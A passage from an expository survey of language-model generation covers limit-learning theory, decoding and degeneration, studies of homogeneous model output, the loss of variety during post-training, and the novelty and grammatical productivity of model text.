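These positive results are consistent with the earlier impossibility theorems because the two use different measures. Density is measured over everything a generator produces during the whole game, and even infinitely many omissions don't lower it if they are sparse. Exact and approximate breadth concern what a generator could produce after learning from a finite sample.

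### Gaps that an average hides

A generator can have high average coverage and still leave large gaps. Suppose it covers all natural numbers except a run starting at each power of two: from 2 to 3, from 4 to 6, from 8 to 11, and so on, with each run one number longer than the last. The gaps grow without limit, but only about 200 of the first million numbers are missing, and the generator's output has lower density 1.

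Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, measure such gaps with the lower Banach density, which is the worst coverage over all long stretches of consecutive strings, not just those that begin at the start of the order. It is 0 in the example with powers of two. If similar strings are close together in the order, a long stretch with hardly any output could be a topic or style that the generator rarely produces.

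By the first measure, a generator can reach the optimal 1/2 on every list, which Kleinberg and Wei call "essentially perfect breadth". By the second, some lists force every generator that eventually stops making errors to leave arbitrarily large gaps.

Whether gaps are unavoidable depends on how the candidates fit inside one another. A candidate is recognisable if some finite sample from it rules out every other candidate that lies inside it. Suppose we cross out all the recognisable candidates, then those recognisable among the rest, and so on. If this removes the true language after finitely many rounds, a generator can guarantee a lower Banach density of 1/2. The number of rounds corresponds to the Cantor–Bendixson rank in topology. In the example of the missing number, the first round removes the sets with one number missing, because no other candidate lies inside them, and the second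 removes the set of all numbers. The list of sets of integers also takes two rounds, so a generator can avoid large gaps there, although approximate breadth is impossible.

For languages that take infinitely many rounds, the best guarantee can be anything from 0 to 1/2. When the strings lie along a line, one generator can achieve the best guarantee for every candidate at once. But language models represent texts as points in a space with many dimensions, where the equivalent of a stretch of the line is a box. There, a generator that achieves the best guarantee for one language may have to accept a weaker one for another, so its designer has to decide which languages matter most.

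### How many examples a generator needs

Generation in the limit allows the last error to come arbitrarily late. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation*, asked how many examples a generator needs to be sure of making no more errors when the list of candidate languages is finite. The generator needs one more example than the size of the largest finite overlap among the candidates. For example, suppose two infinite languages share exactly a thousand strings and the adversary shows those first. No unseen string then belongs to both languages, so any output might be an error.

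These overlaps can be enormous. For three regular languages over a two-letter alphabet, each recognised by a machine with ten internal states, the general upper bound is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ examples. Arenas and colleagues also constructed lists that actually need a doubly exponential number of examples, meaning that the exponent grows exponentially with the number of languages.

For context-free languages, whose grammars can nest phrases inside phrases, no general method can calculate from the grammars how many examples are enough, even with only two candidates. Given any computer program, Arenas and colleagues can construct two grammars whose languages share exactly 2ᵗ strings if the program stops after t steps. A method that calculated a sufficient number of examples from these grammars would also give a limit on t. Running the program up to that limit would then show whether it ever stops, which Alan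 Turing proved no general method can decide. The number of examples needed for each pair of grammars is still finite.

Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit*, tested whether more realistic conditions change this. For regular languages, a few false examples add relatively little to the bound, and having to continue a given prompt leaves it unchanged. Truthful answers to a limited number of questions about whether a string belongs to the language can sometimes reduce the bound exponentially. For context-free languages, the bound stays uncomputable under all of these conditions.

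These bounds concern the last error, which may also be the only one. With two candidate languages, a generator can keep to the strings they share until those run out, and then it makes at most one error, however large the overlap was. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026) proved in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* that for any finite list of N candidates, a generator can keep its total number of errors to at most log₂ N, which means no more than 19 errors for a million candidates.

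Their method gives each of the N candidate languages a weight of 1. The generator outputs the unseen string for which the candidates containing it have the largest total weight. When the next example arrives, candidates that lack it drop to zero, and those that contain it but not the generator's last output double in weight. The total weight never increases, because the candidates that double never outweigh those that drop to zero. The true language doubles in weight with every error, and since its weight can't exceed the initial total of N, the generator makes at most log₂ N errors. A few errors over a lifetime of writing matter little to someone who wants good prose, even if the last one comes late.

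Nobody has measured the overlaps among human languages, but Arenas and colleagues suggest they may be much smaller than in the paper's worst cases, which would help explain why language models need so few examples by comparison.

### What carries over to real writing

The impossibility theorems hold for any learner that has only examples to learn from, so they apply to people as much as to language models. If people do better, they must start with a shorter list of candidate languages or get information from somewhere else, such as corrections or the world outside language. A critic who thinks the theorems limit models but not people would have to show that models lack those advantages.

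The theory also leaves out most of what makes writing good. It defines a language as a fixed set of strings, and each string is either in the set or not, so a generator gets as much credit for "Time is a cupboard" as for "Time is a landlord". Defining the language as the set of apt texts would require every example to be apt, and real training text includes plenty of bad writing. Whether a string is apt also depends on the reader and the occasion. Butoi and Cotterell state the assumption that the true language is on the list from the start. But human languages change as speakers coin words and stretch old ones, so an expression that is outside the language today may be part of it next year.

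The results are more relevant to variety. They show that a generator can become repetitive just by avoiding errors, even without raters who prefer bland answers or sampling settings that favour likely words. But the adversary in these theorems may present examples in the worst order, without keeping to any stable frequencies. Real text has stable frequencies, which a base model learns to match. We can only find out how varied a particular model's writing is by sampling from it.

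## How sampling and post-training affect variety

Even a model with perfect probabilities would write badly if it always produced the most probable text. Researchers met this problem in the late 2010s and found sampling methods that largely avoid it. Assistants now have another problem. Their answers to the same request are often alike, even across different companies' models. The two problems have different causes, though both can look like the natural result of predicting likely words.

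### Why the most probable text is poor text

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely run of 100 tosses is 100 heads, because heads is more likely on every toss. Yet the chance of that run is only about 1 in 38,000. Any particular run with exactly ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less likely, but there are about 17 trillion such runs, and together they have a probability of 13%. The number of tails is between 5 and 15 about 94% of the time.

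Each head has a surprisal of 0.15 bits and each tail 3.32 bits. The run of 100 heads has a total surprisal of about 15 bits, while a run with ten tails has about 47, which is the average for this coin. Information theorists call the runs whose surprisal is close to this average the typical set. As runs get longer, nearly all the probability falls within this set, although the most likely single run, all heads, is outside it.

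In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed what happens when a model keeps choosing the obvious next word. They gave GPT-2 the openings of web pages and had it continue them for up to 200 tokens under different decoding rules. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Beam search keeps several promising partial texts at each step to find a whole text more probable than the greedy one.

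| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.4 | 0.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 73.7% |
| Beam search with 16 partial texts | 1.5 | 28.9% |
| Sampling from the full distribution | 22.7 | 0.2% |
| Sampling from the 40 likeliest tokens | 6.9 | 0.8% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.4% |

A passage counted as a loop if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. In one example, beam search repeated the name of a Mexican university until the passage ended. Each repetition made the next one more probable, so the loop was hard to break.

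Sampling from the full distribution avoided loops but produced text that was too surprising. In a story about stranded whales, the model invented an animal called the "umidauda". Holtzman and colleagues blamed an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that were individually improbable but together got too much probability. Even if only 1% of draws come from the bad part of the tail, 87% of 200-token passages will contain at least one such token, and the model has to continue from it.

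Holtzman and colleagues suspected that human text is less probable because people avoid stating the obvious. They thought larger models trained in the same way were unlikely to solve the problem, because such models must favour "the lowest common denominator". But a perfect model of a coin biased towards heads would rate 100 heads as the most probable run of 100 flips, and sampling from it would still give the right proportion of tails. Repetitive loops come from searching for the most probable text, which training on prediction doesn't require. The model's estimates for unlikely words are a separate source of error, which better models can reduce.

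Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, tested whether people prefer text with roughly average surprisal. Participants rated stories and news summaries, some written by humans and others generated by models using several decoding rules. Texts within one standard deviation of the model's average surprisal got higher ratings than texts outside that range. However, fewer than 5% of the texts were above the range, so the result mainly confirms that people rate overly predictable text lower. Average surprisal can't guarantee quality, since a text could reach it by mixing clichés with nonsense.

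### What truncated sampling cuts off

The usual remedy is to discard the least likely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens, such as the 40 most likely. A fixed number can be too many when only one or two words fit and too few when hundreds do. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the size of the set varies with the context. In the "Time is a" example, "river", "healer" and "thief" have a total probability of 99%. With p = 0.95, nucleus sampling keeps these three and drops "landlord".

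*Locally Typical Sampling*, by Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, proposes applying the idea of the typical set to each word by keeping the tokens whose surprisal is closest to the average for that position. In the same example, the average is 1.54 bits, and "healer" is closest at 1.74, followed by "river" at 1.00, "thief" at 2.40 and "landlord" at 6.64. A strict version of this rule could therefore drop "river", the most probable word, and keep "healer". In tests on stories and summaries, the method matched nucleus and top-k sampling in quality and repeated itself less. But in this example it would drop "landlord" first, because its surprisal is farthest from the average.

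Repeated sampling makes a rare word such as "landlord" more likely to appear in at least one draft, but once truncation has removed the word, no draft will include it unless a different prompt makes it more likely. Holtzman and colleagues saw the same effect when they scored decoding rules with a measure that combines human judgements of quality with a statistical test of variety. Truncated sampling scored nearly zero because it rules out most tokens, although people liked its output. To get a meaningful score, they had to mix a tenth of the original distribution back in.

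Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, explain why truncation works and how it could discard fewer possible tokens. If a model never overestimates a token's probability by more than some amount, any token to which it gives more than that amount must have a true probability above zero. A threshold set at that amount therefore removes all impossible tokens, but it also removes some possible ones. Finlayson and colleagues also used the softmax bottleneck to identify tokens that must be possible even though their estimated probability is low. Their method did better than thresholds when sampling was close to greedy decoding. Neither method tests whether a possible token is apt, such as whether it makes a good metaphor.

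### The Artificial Hivemind

Nucleus sampling is still common, and studies of current models often set p = 0.9. The resulting texts seldom get stuck in loops, but different answers to the same request may resemble one another.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. They gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each. To compare the answers, they used an embedding model, which turns texts with similar content into vectors that point in similar directions. They then measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. The averages for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto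 for a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same nine words.

In the study's best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. On a two-dimensional map of their vectors, the answers appeared to form two groups, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment with 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and added 11 topics, such as love, silence and the internet. They found that the two-dimensional map showed only 25–41% of the variation among the answers. Even on the map, the metaphors about time formed about six groups, and every method they used to count clusters in the full vectors found more than two.

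They also checked the content of the metaphors without using vectors, by having Claude Fable 5, a language model, read all 750 metaphors about time and record each one's vehicle, the thing time is compared to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers contained several metaphors. Ten other vehicles appeared in at least seven answers each, and another 23 were rarer. In data that Jiang and colleagues shared from 43 other models, a river appeared in 90.2% of the answers and weaving in only 3.3%. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong for both sets of data, in which one vehicle was far more common than the rest and many others appeared rarely.

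Even with this correction, the models do not look very inventive. Much of the tail came from 132 answers that listed several metaphors instead of choosing one, and these came mainly from five of the models. Of the 617 answers that chose one metaphor, 85.1% used a river. Their variety was equivalent to 1.86 equally common metaphors, less than two equal clusters would give. However, time was the least varied of the twelve topics by the measures of similarity within a single model.

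Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which average about 0.11. But two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary even if they express different ideas. In the original data, Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of answers with different ideas typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, the level meant to indicate convergence. A river metaphor and a thief metaphor could therefore count as nearly the same answer. Answers to the same request still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remained.

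In the original study, Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each request from all 25 models and counted how many models had written them. The count was about 8. It would be 1 if every model had its own distinct way of answering and about 22 if the models were interchangeable, so 8 is closer to the count for distinct models. The study has no comparable count for 25 people, so it is hard to say whether 8 is high.

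Schaeffer and colleagues criticise one version of Jiang and colleagues' paper for concluding that only changes in training would fix the problem. The paper based this conclusion on the finding that min-p, a sampling rule meant to increase variety, had left most answers similar. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that human ratings collected by the inventors of min-p don't show that it increases variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other remedies. In another version, Jiang and colleagues are more cautious. They describe "two visually prominent regions" on the map, treat the unrelated answers as a guide to the scale and not as a matched baseline, and call training one part of a broader solution.

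Schaeffer and colleagues tested a different remedy by rewording the request in five ways. In one version, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they told it to work out which metaphor most language models would produce and then choose a different approach. All five increased the measured variety of the vectors. With the poet prompt, the number of directions in which the pooled answers effectively varied rose from 44 to 120.

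Prompting had a smaller effect on ideas. The most common idea for a topic fell from 48% of the answers that could be classified to about 35% under the strongest prompts. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a rise that could be due to chance, and about twice as many answers couldn't be classified. The researchers didn't test whether the new metaphors were any good. Prompting changes what models write, but much of the measured gain may be new wording for familiar ideas.

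### Are people more varied?

Neither study shows that people would do better. "Time is a river" is one of the oldest metaphors, so a group of people might choose it often too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants but suspected that most answers came from language models.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares answers from language models with human answers from an existing collection written by volunteers. The researchers chose 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages, most prompts having about three human answers, and gave them to 23 open-weight models. Different models' answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.750, against 0.657 for different people's answers. Repeated answers from a single model had a similarity of 0.857. Comparing one model's repeated answers with answers from several people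 would be an unfair test of individual creativity, but Davey and colleagues defend the comparison because many people consult the same model when they would otherwise hear from many different people.

Here people and models answered the same prompts, which partly supplies the missing baseline. Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in 12 of the 13 languages, with Basque the exception. The gap was larger for repeated answers from one model, and it appeared in all 13 languages. This larger gap also appeared with two other embedding models and with a simple count of shared four-character strings. It persisted when the researchers cut every text to 500 characters, which matters because the models wrote about four times as much as the people.

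But the study measures the similarity of texts rather than ideas, so assistants that share a tone and a way of organising an answer will score as similar even when they disagree. The researchers checked the effects of length and of the embedding model only for repeated answers from one model, so the fairer comparison between different models and different people has less support. The human answers scored 0.657, below the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for model answers with different ideas. This might be because a shared style makes all model answers more alike, but the prompts were different, so the topics could also explain the gap.

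The models whose output looked most varied were often the worst. Some very small models produced incoherent text in Japanese and Basque, which lowered their similarity scores. In general, the better a model could translate into a language, the less varied its answers in that language were compared with people's. Without a check on quality, a poor model can therefore score well on variety.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoided the problem of style by asking models for a single word. He gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and counted exact matches. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and "hammer" made up 95% for tools. When the models could pick any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

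For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers with the first example each American student gave when surveys asked for a list. The most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average and 36% of the students', and the models were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. For instance, only 31% of students listed "oak" first among trees. Countries were one exception, because two-thirds of the students named the United States first, while the models spread their answers across Japan, France, Canada and others.

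The students answered a slightly different question, about twenty years earlier. They were also more alike than people in general, so the true gap is probably larger. This comparison is the clearest evidence that models as a group choose from fewer options than people. It covers only one-word answers, and nobody yet has an equally good comparison for metaphors.

Parikh also found that models which avoid the favourite tend to agree on the next choice. Of the answers that named an inventor other than Edison, 95% were Tesla. Asking for originality can replace one favourite with another. In an earlier round with 44 models, asking for an unusual fruit raised the number of different fruits from 4 to 12, but 44% of the answers were "durian".

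### Where in training the variety goes

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced when Olmo 3's answers became more alike, which was possible because its developers published the model after each stage of training. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, stories and questions about values.

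The Think and Instruct versions went through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then direct preference optimization (DPO), and finally reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. DPO trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate model to predict ratings. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The table shows how the average difference in meaning between answers changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

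| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think model learned from about 2.3 million examples of reasoning from only two other models, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. Instruct also started from the fine-tuned Think model, so its fine-tuning restored some of the variety that Think had already lost. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determines when variety disappears, since the same sequence of methods had different effects. They recommend using more than one or two models as teachers. But both versions finished with about the same variety, so better data might only delay the loss. The comparison can't fully separate the effects of data and method, because the two versions started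 fine-tuning from different points.

Some of the loss of variety is desirable, because a model that stops making mistakes gives fewer different answers. Karouzos and colleagues measured this by comparing variety among all answers with variety among only the correct ones. On one programming test, less than 10% of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained.

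Losing variety is harder to justify in stories, which have no correct answer. For each story prompt, the base model's 16 attempts were as varied as about 7 completely different texts. After post-training, this fell to about 2.6. The wording became more varied at the same time, so the later models were expressing similar content in many different words. In this experiment, stories improved only when they also became more alike. When a language model was used as the judge, stories from the Think and Instruct models beat the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all the base model's variety in stories but won only about half of its comparisons.

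Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering causes the narrowing. When they prevented the Think models from reasoning, accuracy fell on harder tasks, but the answers stayed about as similar to one another, except that stories became slightly more varied. Parikh found a clearer effect in assistants that let users switch reasoning off. Of 25 such assistants, 22 gave more conventional one-word answers with reasoning on. Reasoning can help a model plan a joke or a rhyme, but it can also lead to safer answers.

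Karouzos and colleagues infer from the test without reasoning that changes at the time of use cannot fully restore variety. However, that test provides little evidence about prompts, and rewording the requests for metaphors did affect variety.

### Familiar answers and verbalized sampling

Two further arguments try to explain why training on preferences would narrow a model's output. The simpler one concerns reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Developers measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and a number β determines how heavily it counts. The goal is to maximise the average score minus β times the divergence. The distribution that does this best is

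P(y) ∝ P₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where P₀(y) is the starting model's probability for a complete answer y, r(y) is the answer's score, and ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to sum to one.

Suppose two metaphors start out equally likely, but one scores 0.3 points higher. With β = 0.1, the formula makes it e³, or about 20, times as likely as the other, a split of 95% to 5%. With β = 1, the split would be only 57% to 43%. If the two metaphors have the same score, the ratio between their probabilities stays the same, so a good answer that was rare at the start remains rare. GX-Chen and colleagues, cited by Karouzos and colleagues, argue that common settings specify a target with a single peak. If so, the training is designed to produce the narrowing, and training the model more thoroughly would not prevent it.

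DPO derives from the same goal, so this argument may help explain the Instruct model's drop at that stage. It can't explain the larger drops during fine-tuning, when the model was only imitating examples. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage used no KL penalty.

The other argument concerns the people who rate answers. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. Jiayi Zhang and colleagues, who developed verbalized sampling, call the resulting preference for conventional text typicality bias. A simple model of it adds a bonus to each answer's score in proportion to the logarithm of its starting probability. If α is the size of the bonus, the formula becomes

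P(y) ∝ P₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(r(y)/β)

where r(y) now stands for the answer's real quality. Raising the probabilities to a power greater than one has the same effect as lowering the temperature, but on whole answers instead of tokens. Suppose raters think our four metaphors for time equally good apart from their familiarity, and the bonus is four times β. Raising the probabilities to the fifth power takes "river" from 50% to 92% and leaves "thief" with less than 1%. A slight preference for the familiar can therefore have a large effect when β is small.

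Verbalized sampling is a prompting method meant to avoid this. The user asks for, say, five metaphors with a probability for each, and then draws one of them. A river may be the most typical single metaphor, but a list of five rivers would be very odd, so asking for a list should make the model more likely to use alternatives it learned from its training text.

Schaeffer and colleagues list verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several answers with a probability for each, among the prompting methods that earlier work found to increase measured variety. It may work because asking for a list brings out metaphors that single answers miss. In their data, 26 of the 37 things that time was compared to appeared only in answers that listed several metaphors. However, the model writes the listed probabilities as text, and they need not match the ones it actually uses to generate answers. Someone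 also has to pick a metaphor from the list, and a random draw from five won't reliably find the best one.

### How much comes from predicting text

Parikh tested several open models at different stages of training on his one-word requests. The 32-billion-parameter base version of Olmo 3.1 gave the most popular answer among the 105 models 23% of the time. Fine-tuning raised this to 54%, and the later stages changed it little. Part of the increase came from the model learning to answer questions at all.

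To separate the two effects, Parikh compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the leading candidates in each category. The base model already ranked the overall favourite first in 68% of categories, compared with about 17% by chance, and fine-tuning did not change that figure. The base model's preference for "oak" came from predicting text, and fine-tuning made it produce "oak" far more consistently. Fine-tuning can also create new favourites. The base model never produced "serendipity" in 199 attempts, while the fine-tuned version did so 14% of the time.

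These open models learn many of their preferences from text prediction, and later training causes most of the concentration on those preferences. In Olmo 3, post-training removed about two-thirds of the base model's variety in meaning, although some of that variety was error. It is harder to say how much truncated sampling contributes, because most of these studies kept their sampling settings fixed. Truncation makes rare words unavailable, but it can't by itself explain why a model's output becomes so much less varied after fine-tuning when the sampling settings stay the same.

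Companies rarely publish the intermediate stages of their best assistants, so applying these results to them involves some guesswork. But a comparison of two DeepSeek models built on the same base suggests that how narrow a model's answers are depends on decisions made after the base is trained. Parikh scored models by how surprising their answers were given the other models' answers. DeepSeek v3-0324 scored 1.61 bits, close to the typical assistant, and gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories. The later v3.2, which had further training and a new reinforcement learning recipe, scored 3.23 bits and gave the same answer every time in only 7 categories.

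## New words and new sentence patterns

Most long sentences are new, whoever writes them, so writing one proves little about a model. Even a model that compares time to a river in most of its answers can do it. It is harder to extend the patterns of a language to words and situations that the training text did not cover. Researchers study this ability by counting the new parts of a model's text, testing models on invented words, and asking them about words coined after their training text ended.

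### How much of a model's text is new

An n-gram is a sequence of n words or tokens. "The cat sat down" contains three 2-grams, or bigrams: "the cat", "cat sat" and "sat down". An n-gram in a model's output is novel if it never occurs in the training text. Everyone reuses short sequences such as "of the", so the number of novel n-grams in a model's output is informative only when compared with the number in new human text of the same kind.

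*How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison for GPT-2 and three smaller models, using a set of tests called RAVEN. Each model continued the openings of real documents, sampling each token from the 40 most likely. In the smaller models' text, 2–3% of two-word sequences and 17–22% of three-word sequences were novel, compared with 6% and 31% in the human continuations. Sequences longer than six words were novel more often in the models' text than in the human text.

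Sentence structure followed the same pattern. About 83% of one model's sentences had an overall grammatical structure found in no training sentence, compared with 82% for people. But only 7% of its grammatical links between two particular words, such as a verb and its subject, were new, compared with 13% for people. The models were putting word pairs from the training text into new sentence structures. They also occasionally copied long passages, which tended to occur many times in the training text. GPT-2 sometimes copied passages of more than 1,000 words.

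*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) repeated the comparison for the Pythia models, whose training text has 334 billion tokens, and found the opposite pattern. Bigrams were novel more often in the largest model's text than in human text (8% against 5%), while ten-token sequences were novel less often (93% against 98%).

Differences in method may explain much of this reversal. Merrill and colleagues sampled from the full distribution, and when McCoy and colleagues did that, their models' short sequences were also more novel than the human ones. Lower temperatures and truncated sampling reduced novelty in both studies. For long sequences, the choice of human text matters more. A quarter of the documents that Pythia's developers withheld from training shared a run of 50 tokens with the training text, because web collections are full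 of duplicates. The model's text looked more novel than the withheld documents at every length. Merrill and colleagues therefore used human text from after the collection date, and the model's long sequences were less novel only in that comparison. Duplicates may have made the human text look less novel in the RAVEN study too.

Neither study suggests that models mostly copy. Even by the lower count, 93% of ten-token sequences were new, and many of the copied ones were software licences and standard lines of code. But Merrill and colleagues found that larger models copied more than smaller ones.

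McCoy and colleagues also checked by hand the words that GPT-2 had coined, such as "IKEA-ness" and "Swissified". They judged that 96% were well formed and 94% fitted the grammar of their sentences, compared with 99% and 97% of the new words in human text. GPT-2 did worse on meaning. About 7% of its new words clearly did not suit their context, compared with 0.1% for people. For example, it described a "no-knockout" version of something as the version in which you can be knocked out. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so its performance is a minimum for what language models can do. These figures show that even a weak model had learned how to form English words before it could reliably use them with the right meaning.

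Counting n-grams doesn't distinguish good new phrases from bad ones. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in short passages of fiction written by people and models. An expression counted as creative if it was original, made sense by itself and suited its context. For the quarter of expressions with the most novel wording, about 91% of the judgements were that the expression wasn't creative. The writers also judged some quite ordinary wording creative, such as "Even when you're here, you're not here".

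Unusual wording was less likely than ordinary wording to suit the context in passages by two open models, but not in human prose. The odds that a writer called an expression creative were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for the human text. That estimate is based on only five passages from each model, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from under a third to over nine-tenths. The human passages also came from *The New Yorker*, a much higher standard than ordinary human writing.

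### Stretching a pattern and holding back

Linguists who study how grammar develops from use describe two habits that let speakers say new things within limits. Both involve constructions, which are sentence patterns that have their own meanings and restrict which words can fill them.

In coercion, a construction gives a word a meaning it does not normally have. In "I drank the bottle", listeners take "the bottle" to mean its contents because "drank" normally takes a liquid as its object. In preemption, speakers avoid a form that would make sense because they always hear an established alternative instead. "The asleep cat purred" sounds wrong to most English speakers, who say "the sleeping cat" or "the cat that was asleep". The meaning of "asleep" does not explain this, and few speakers know that words such as "asleep" and "aloft" began as prepositional phrases.

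Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on both habits in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*. They used real words and nonce words (words invented for an experiment), so that a model could not rely on having seen the answer.

The coercion test used the fact that English speakers readily name a container to mean its contents but seldom do the reverse. Each text spent four sentences establishing what a made-up word meant, then used the word in the other sense. In one text, Jim rinses "the glempkit" under the tap, puts it on the stove, corks it and lifts it by the rim, so it must be a container. The last sentence is "Then he sipped the glempkit." The competing text introduces "tropmir" as a substance that Jim dissolves and spreads, and ends with him chipping it, as if it were a container. Two human annotators preferred the first kind of text, where a container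 stands for its contents, 94% of the time. Qwen3-32B made the expected choice in 85% of the pairs and GPT-5.4 in 75%. The other five models scored between 49% and 65%, where guessing would give 50%. With 60 pairs, a score of 60% could easily be luck, so the conclusion that models coerce holds for the two best models and is doubtful for most of the rest.

To test preemption, Bonial and colleagues replaced "asleep" with made-up words such as "asneld", and "sleeping" with made-up words such as "blelming". The table shows how often people and GPT-5.4 put each kind of word before the noun, as in "the asneld cat", instead of after it, as in "the cat that was asneld".

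| | Words like "asleep" | Words like "sleeping" |
|---|---|---|
| People, real words | 20% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4, real words | 22.5% | 95% |
| People, nonce words | 62% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4, nonce words | 75% | 65% |

With real words, GPT-5.4 followed the restriction at least as strictly as people did. With nonce words, people still followed the restriction, though less strictly, while GPT-5.4 slightly favoured the opposite pattern, and no model came close to the human difference of 26 points. When the researchers asked directly, the leading models almost always grouped "asneld" with "asleep", but they did not use this category when choosing a sentence.

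A third experiment tested a distinction between verbs. English speakers say "I gave him the ball" but prefer "push the box to me" to "push me the box". When context presented a made-up verb as a kind of giving or hauling, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o-mini kept part of this distinction, while most of the other models lost it. The distinction depends partly on meaning, which may be why it carries over to new words more easily.

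Bonial and colleagues suggest that next-token prediction gives a model no direct signal for comparing what people say with what they never say. This claim seems too strong for real words. Whenever "the sleeping cat" appears in training, the program lowers the scores of the tokens that did not follow "the", including "asleep". Millions of such corrections can teach a model to avoid "the asleep cat". A nonce word does not appear in training, so the model would have to extend the restriction from other words of its type.

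These corrections also differ from preemption, which gives special weight to alternatives with the same meaning. Children sometimes say things like "Mom laughed the baby" and later stop, although adults rarely correct them. One explanation, preemption, is that they keep hearing "Mom made the baby laugh" instead. Another, entrenchment, is that hearing "laugh" in any of its usual patterns gradually rules out the unusual one. Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, tested whether language models give same-meaning alternatives this special weight.

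Wang and colleagues trained small models on about 26 million words of conversation between children and their caregivers. For some models, they removed every sentence of the "made me laugh" type for a given verb. For others, they removed the same number of other sentences with that verb. The models trained without "made me laugh" gave "Tommy laughed me" a lower probability than the other models did, which is the opposite of what preemption predicts. The models apparently learned from "made me laugh" that "laughed me" might be possible too, perhaps because verbs like "boil" allow both "she boiled the water" and "she got the water to boil". The result matched the direction preemption predicts only when the researchers removed such sentences for all verbs together, and even then the effect was weak.

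The models nevertheless avoided the error. When they had the full text, they gave "Tommy made Mary laugh" a higher probability than "Tommy laughed Mary", and did the same for the other five verbs of this type. They had learned the right restriction in a different way from the one many psychologists propose for children, though children may use both.

The missing habit matters less for the quality of a model's prose than for theories of learning. Writers seldom need a new adjective of the "asleep" type, and even people put made-up ones before the noun 62% of the time. The human figures also come from an earlier experiment in which participants produced sentences, whereas the models chose between two options. The gap does limit how models extend grammar to new words, but a reader would rarely come across it.

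### Judging grammar and untangling clauses

These experiments compare closely matched sentences because raw probability is a poor test of grammar. In an example from Futrell and Mahowald, GPT-2 rates the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" about 64 times as probable as the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired", because the second sentence uses rarer words. A fair test changes only the grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", although "cabinet" is singular. GPT-2 did so in all but a few such cases, while people asked to produce the verb get it right about 85% of the time.

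A model can still succeed on matched pairs by using a shortcut. On parts of BLiMP, a widely used collection of such pairs, a simple model that only counts short word sequences does fairly well. Good scores are more convincing when a model can't get them from familiar word sequences, whatever those scores prove about linguistic theory.

Centre-embedded sentences place one clause inside another, as in "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over." The truck hit the car, the car bumped the bicycle, and the bicycle fell over. The grammar allows any number of layers, but people rarely write more than one or two, so a model has few examples of deeper nesting to copy.

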